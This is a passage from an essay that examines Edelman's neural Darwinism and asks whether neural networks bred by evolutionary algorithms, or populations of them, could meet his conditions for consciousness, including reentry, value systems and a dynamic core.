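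It is harder to say whether somatic selection is necessary, because it shaped the groups and connections a brain has now and may also be part of how the core works from moment to moment. A brain might need the ongoing selection to be conscious even if its groups and connections could have formed some other way.

### Breeding in place of evolution

Edelman wrote in 1993 that the body and nervous system of a creature like Darwin III must contain structures that reflect earlier evolutionary selection for values, though its designers supplied them by hand. He also called the values arbitrary. Each version had specific values, but they stood for many possible traits that evolution might have produced.

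Population selection could still have a role, because if a designer can take the place of evolution, a breeding program can too. The Capture the Flag project came close to this when selection adjusted the agents' internal rewards, and Ackley and Littman came closer with their inherited evaluation networks.

Edelman and colleagues describe consciousness as a product of both evolution and development. But Edelman dated the appearance of primary consciousness to about 225 to 250 million years ago, after evolutionary selection had already been acting on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. If he was right, selection across a population of animals is not sufficient for consciousness, and selection across a population of networks is probably not sufficient either.

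A designer could in principle specify the same anatomy and values without breeding, but breeding might be the practical way to find them. Fernando and colleagues explain its advantage with molecules. A protein chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test one by one. In simulations of RNA, a simpler kind of molecule, a population of 10,000 typically reached its target within about 100 generations of mutation and selection, or about a million candidates. A brain with value systems and reentry is a much harder target, so this result is a reason to try breeding but doesn't show that it would succeed.

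The choice of fitness score would matter because, in Edelman's theory, experience has no effects of its own, so no score based on behaviour can reward it directly. But a score can reward behaviour that requires a dynamic core. Planning under novel conditions may be one such behaviour, since Edelman and colleagues argue that unconscious discriminations could not generally contribute to it. An engineer who accepted this argument would breed networks on unfamiliar problems that required planning, and would then have to check that the winners had not found a simpler method.

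### The resulting organisation

Edelman and Reeke's program could save a trained automaton, which makes it possible to separate an automaton's history from its present organisation. Suppose a much more advanced automaton developed a dynamic core through years of somatic selection, and an engineer then loaded an exact copy of its simulated brain into a second body of the same design. The copy would have the same groups, connection strengths and values without having gone through the selection that produced them.

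If both automata look at the same ball and their brains go through the same activity, it is hard to see why only the original would be conscious. Tononi and Edelman require a core to be integrated over hundreds of milliseconds and to have many possible patterns, but they do not require it to have a particular history.

Selection set the strengths that the engineer copied, so a defender of somatic selection could reply that the copy still depends on the original's history. But someone could in principle have typed in the same strengths by hand. Edelman and Tononi's remarks on the meaning of signals also fit this view. They point out that a Chinese character sends the same information to the eyes of someone who reads Chinese and someone who does not, but it affects the signals already passing between groups in each brain differently. Learning created that difference, but it can affect what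 happens now only through the traces it left in the connections.

Edelman and colleagues' proposal for a conscious artifact is the clearest support for judging a system by its organisation. They wanted to build one because researchers cannot trace every chain of cause and effect in a living brain, but could record and alter any part of an artifact.

They proposed a device that would explore its surroundings on its own and learn from them. Its simulated brain would have a dynamic core, a value system and a global workspace. They illustrated the workspace with a thirsty giraffe that sees a watering hole. Within about 300 milliseconds, this percept may reach the brain areas that update the giraffe's memory, map its surroundings, plan its actions and prepare its muscles.

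In their view, the body matters because brain, body and world work together. Movement changes what an animal perceives, and signals from its body contribute to its sense of self. Edelman also wrote, in an earlier book that Fehlinger quotes, that an artifact would need several senses, sophisticated means of movement and a large number of simulated neurons.

Edelman and colleagues didn't know how many neurons would be enough. If it took millions of neurons and billions of synapses, computing power might be a limit. They thought far fewer might be enough for a particular ability such as mental imagery, and cited a robot that navigated a maze using a simulated hippocampus.

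They chose imagery as the critical test. In a mental rotation task, for instance, a person imagines how an object would look if it were turned. Reentry could make this possible by letting a brain area that normally responds to sensory input respond similarly without that input.

Success on the test would be relevant to consciousness only if researchers could show that the artifact produced the image through reentrant activity. An ordinary graphics program can rotate a three-dimensional shape by calculating the new position of each point, and nobody takes that as a sign of experience. Edelman and colleagues called imagery suggestive of consciousness and described the features of their artifact as "key to success", which is weaker than calling them sufficient.

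None of the bred systems in the table has been shown to meet all these conditions. Polyworld's agents explore and learn, but they have no value system. A language model tuned on number puzzles by an evolution strategy has no body to explore with. But a bred network that met all the conditions would be as good a candidate for consciousness as a hand-designed one.

Integrated information theory also judges a system by its present organisation, but the conditions that Oizumi and colleagues state do not require neuronal groups or a value system. Neurons or logic gates could meet them. Edelman and colleagues thought that integration alone left too much unexplained, including how conscious states refer to things and change with attention.

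The conditions for the artifact include learning, so "organisation" here covers both its wiring and how it keeps changing as it acts. In Edelman's theory, a brain changes through selection.

### Selection during operation

Edelman's description of reentry is the best evidence that selection has to continue while a conscious system operates. He called reentry "a higher order selectional process" and reported that in his group's models of vision, linking an object's parts depended strongly on rapid changes in connection strengths. A network with all its weights frozen could have two-way wiring, but it could not link parts this way.

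Those models show how one design worked, but they do not rule out a network that links features by other means, such as changing activity without changing the connections. Edelman would have had reason to doubt that such a network had reentry in his full sense, because in his theory earlier reentrant activity strengthens some of the connections.

**The Turing machine conjecture.** In *A Universe of Consciousness*, Edelman and Tononi conjectured more broadly that organisms and artifacts are of only two fundamental kinds, Turing machines and selectional systems. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols. The mathematician Alan Turing devised it to define what a step-by-step procedure can calculate.

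According to the passage that Fehlinger quotes, selection is more fundamental than logic because it came first. Natural selection produced brains, and people later developed logic. Edelman and Tononi thought that the ability to recognise patterns might exceed the ability to prove propositions by logic. They did not claim that selection could replace logic, and they wrote that discovering a third way of "patterning thought" would be momentous.

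The conjecture alone does not imply that only selectional systems can be conscious. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Edelman and colleagues' argument that conscious brains must rely on selection to cope with novelty. Together they set a demanding test for bred networks. A population is a selectional system while the program is breeding it. Once breeding ends and an engineer freezes the winner's weights, the winner carries out a fixed series of calculations, so it would be classed with Turing machines even though selection produced it.

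An evolutionary algorithm seems to belong to both kinds. Its program compares scores, copies genomes and makes random changes, and a Turing machine can carry out each step. Ordinary computers usually generate their "random" numbers by a fixed rule, so restarting the program with the same seed can produce exactly the same evolutionary history. Darwin III presents the same difficulty, because it was one of Edelman's own examples of a selectional system and it ran on a supercomputer.

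One possible answer is that a computer only simulates selection. Fernando and colleagues describe a case where this is right. Manfred Eigen's equation predicts how the concentrations of competing molecules change. A computer that solves the equation calculates these concentrations, but nothing replicates.

In a genetic algorithm, by contrast, strings of ones and zeros really do multiply in the computer's memory. A program might store 100 strings, delete the 50 worst and copy the 50 best with small changes. Fernando and colleagues count these strings as units of selection. Similarly, the stored connection strengths in Darwin III really changed, and those changes altered its movements.

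Edelman seems to have allowed that a simulation could be conscious. In a passage quoted by Fehlinger, he wrote that there was no reason in principle why someone could not "by selective principles" simulate a brain with primary consciousness, if the simulation had the appropriate parts. He expected severe constraints on such a design but did not insist on carbon chemistry. When he wrote elsewhere that a theory of a hurricane is not a hurricane, he meant that a scientific description cannot give its reader the experience it describes.

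A better answer is that the two kinds describe different levels. John Maynard Smith, reviewing a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, noted that arithmetic can run on gear wheels, transistors or jets of water. Selection can likewise run on a machine that follows rules. Darwin III's program specified how connections should change, but not which movements to make. On this interpretation, "selectional" describes how a system arrives at its behaviour, and the hardware can be a Turing machine.

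This makes the conjecture consistent with Edelman's own models, but it also makes the two categories harder to separate. An engineer who trains a network by gradient descent doesn't write down the solution either. Erden and Faltings regard such training as a single round of selection. Edelman would probably have objected that the training signal is an error supplied from outside, in which case a trained network is not a selectional system by his definition. The network runs as a program, but nobody arrived at its behaviour by logic. It might therefore be an example of the third way that Edelman and Tononi had not found, or a reason to doubt that their two categories cover everything.

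### What if Edelman's process isn't Darwinian?

Francis Crick wrote in 1989 that he could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and what happens in the developing brain. One of his objections concerned Edelman's simulation of touch maps, which began with a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct neuronal groups. Crick accepted that the simulation selected synapses, but he thought the change was too extreme to call selection of groups. He suggested the term "group formation" instead.

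The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod came to the opposite conclusion. Edelman cited his 1989 article, *Darwinian selection in the brain*, in defence of the theory, and Fernando and colleagues quote his direct response to Crick, which they date to 1990. Michod compared natural selection with selection in the brain. Animals differ in how well they suit their environment, so they differ in reproductive success, and inheritance then changes how common their genes are. Neuronal groups differ in their connections, so they differ in how strongly they first respond to a stimulus, and changes in their synapses then alter how likely they are to respond again.

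In Michod's comparison, the chance of responding takes the place of reproduction. Fernando and colleagues think that Crick, Michod and Edelman were all misled because "selection" has two meanings, which George Price distinguished. The first is choosing from an existing set, as when someone turning a radio dial selects a station without creating new ones. The second is natural selection, in which offspring are new individuals and can have traits that no parent had. Price designed his equation to cover both meanings, so it cannot show that the brain is Darwinian in the second, narrower sense.

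Maynard Smith's requirements of multiplication, inheritance and variability are stricter. A fire multiplies, but it doesn't pass on variations that could accumulate into adaptations. A mule is alive but doesn't multiply, and neuronal groups don't multiply either. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places neural Darwinism halfway between hill-climbing and a full evolutionary search.

NEAT genomes meet all of Maynard Smith's requirements, so if Crick was right, bred networks are more literally Darwinian than brains. If consciousness required literal Darwinian evolution, a population of pole-balancing networks would meet that requirement and a human brain might not. Since humans are the clearest case of conscious beings, a theory of consciousness cannot require selection to be literally Darwinian.

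*Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* similarly defends Edelman, suggesting that conscious, intentional behaviour may well depend on neuronal selection, which requires a repertoire of options but no replicator. It accepts that the name "neural Darwinism" may have been unfortunate, because the theory is not a theory of evolution.

Whether selection involves copying is also a separate question from where it occurs. Lymphocytes multiply, inherit and vary inside one body, so their selection is both somatic and literally Darwinian. Some researchers who have looked for replication in the brain suggest that patterns of neural activity might copy themselves. If they are right, real evolution occurs within individual brains. That would answer Crick's objection, but it would not make selection across a population of whole networks any more relevant to consciousness.

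### Both kinds of selection in recent AI research

One way to apply variation and selection to AI is to evolve a genome, build a system from it, test the system and repeat. Erden and Faltings (2025) prefer to put variation and selection inside the learning process of a single system, partly because this avoids having to build and test so many systems.

Erden and Faltings want a learning system to generate new variants only where a new task needs them, so that it can keep its existing skills. They argue that gradient descent cannot do this. Their biological examples, the immune system and the pruning of surplus synapses in a developing brain, are close to Edelman's.

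This proposal closely resembles an argument for somatic selection over population selection, but its purpose is to build AI systems that keep learning and that people can understand. Its proponents think similar principles may underlie natural intelligence. They also acknowledge that some early systems built on these ideas have had trouble scaling, so the proposal still needs testing at larger scales.

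Other researchers combine the two levels. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) breeds the wiring and lets reward change the weights. This is close to the division of labour Edelman described between evolution and learning, except that the reward comes from outside the network. But breeding does not always leave a role for learning, as Medvid and colleagues (2026) found with their simulated arm. An engineer who wants breeding to produce somatic selection therefore needs tasks that fixed connections cannot handle well.

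### Could a population be conscious as a whole?

The discussion so far has treated each bred network as the possible subject of experience. A population could instead be one large subject with networks as its parts. Edelman did describe brains as populations of neuronal groups, and he called his account a population theory.

A population of networks fails his test for a dynamic core, however. To find the strongly interacting cluster that makes up a core, Edelman and Tononi proposed an index:

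functional clustering = integration within a subset / mutual information between the subset and the rest

Suppose a population has two networks, A and B, each with two units. Each unit is on half the time. The two units in each network always match, but A and B vary independently.

| Subset | Integration within it | Mutual information with the rest | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units of A | 1 bit | 0 bits | No upper limit |
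| Both units of B | 1 bit | 0 bits | No upper limit |
| One unit from each | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

Because the index puts a boundary around each network, it can show where one possible subject ends and another begins, which neural complexity cannot do.

The networks in a population may be statistically related even when they are not connected. After population-based training copies a network's weights, the copy and the original will respond similarly to the same picture, so an observer could predict much of one network's activity from the other's. To check for a connection, a researcher could disturb one network while both were running. If the other network did not change, the similarity came from the copied weights and the shared input.

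Members of a population influence each other through scores and copied weights, but too slowly and in the wrong way to form a dynamic core. After a Capture the Flag agent's weights were replaced, it played 1,000 games before they could be replaced again. At five minutes a game, that is about 83 hours of play, whereas a dynamic core has to integrate its activity within hundreds of milliseconds. Copying also runs in only one direction and replaces weights instead of exchanging signals.

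Even neurons in the same brain don't all contribute to experience. Edelman and Tononi propose that people don't feel their blood pressure rise and fall because the neurons that respond to it are functionally disconnected from the core. There is even less reason to think that networks with no connections between them belong to one core.

Integrated information theory implies the same answer for networks that run on separate, unconnected machines, because the population as a whole would have no integrated information. Oizumi and colleagues also hold that every experience has definite borders. If the population runs on one computer, a researcher would have to analyse the computer's circuits, because the theory applies to physical mechanisms. The program's division into members might not match any division in the hardware.

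Either theory would allow at most a separate subject in each member of such a population. Edelman wrote that no two subjects can have identical core activity, because the core has so many possible patterns of connection. A perfect match between living brains would be extraordinarily unlikely. But an engineer could copy a software network, give both copies the same input and random numbers, and get exactly the same activity in each. If the network had a dynamic core, two subjects would then have identical core activity. Edelman's statement is therefore better understood as a fact about brains than as a condition of being a subject.

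Connecting the members could change the answer for the population as a whole. Suppose an engineer linked 30 trained networks with dense two-way connections, let those connections change with use, and gave the networks a single shared body and value system. If their activity became integrated quickly enough, the networks might form a single core. They would then be parts of one larger network, and selection that strengthened some of them over others would be somatic selection.
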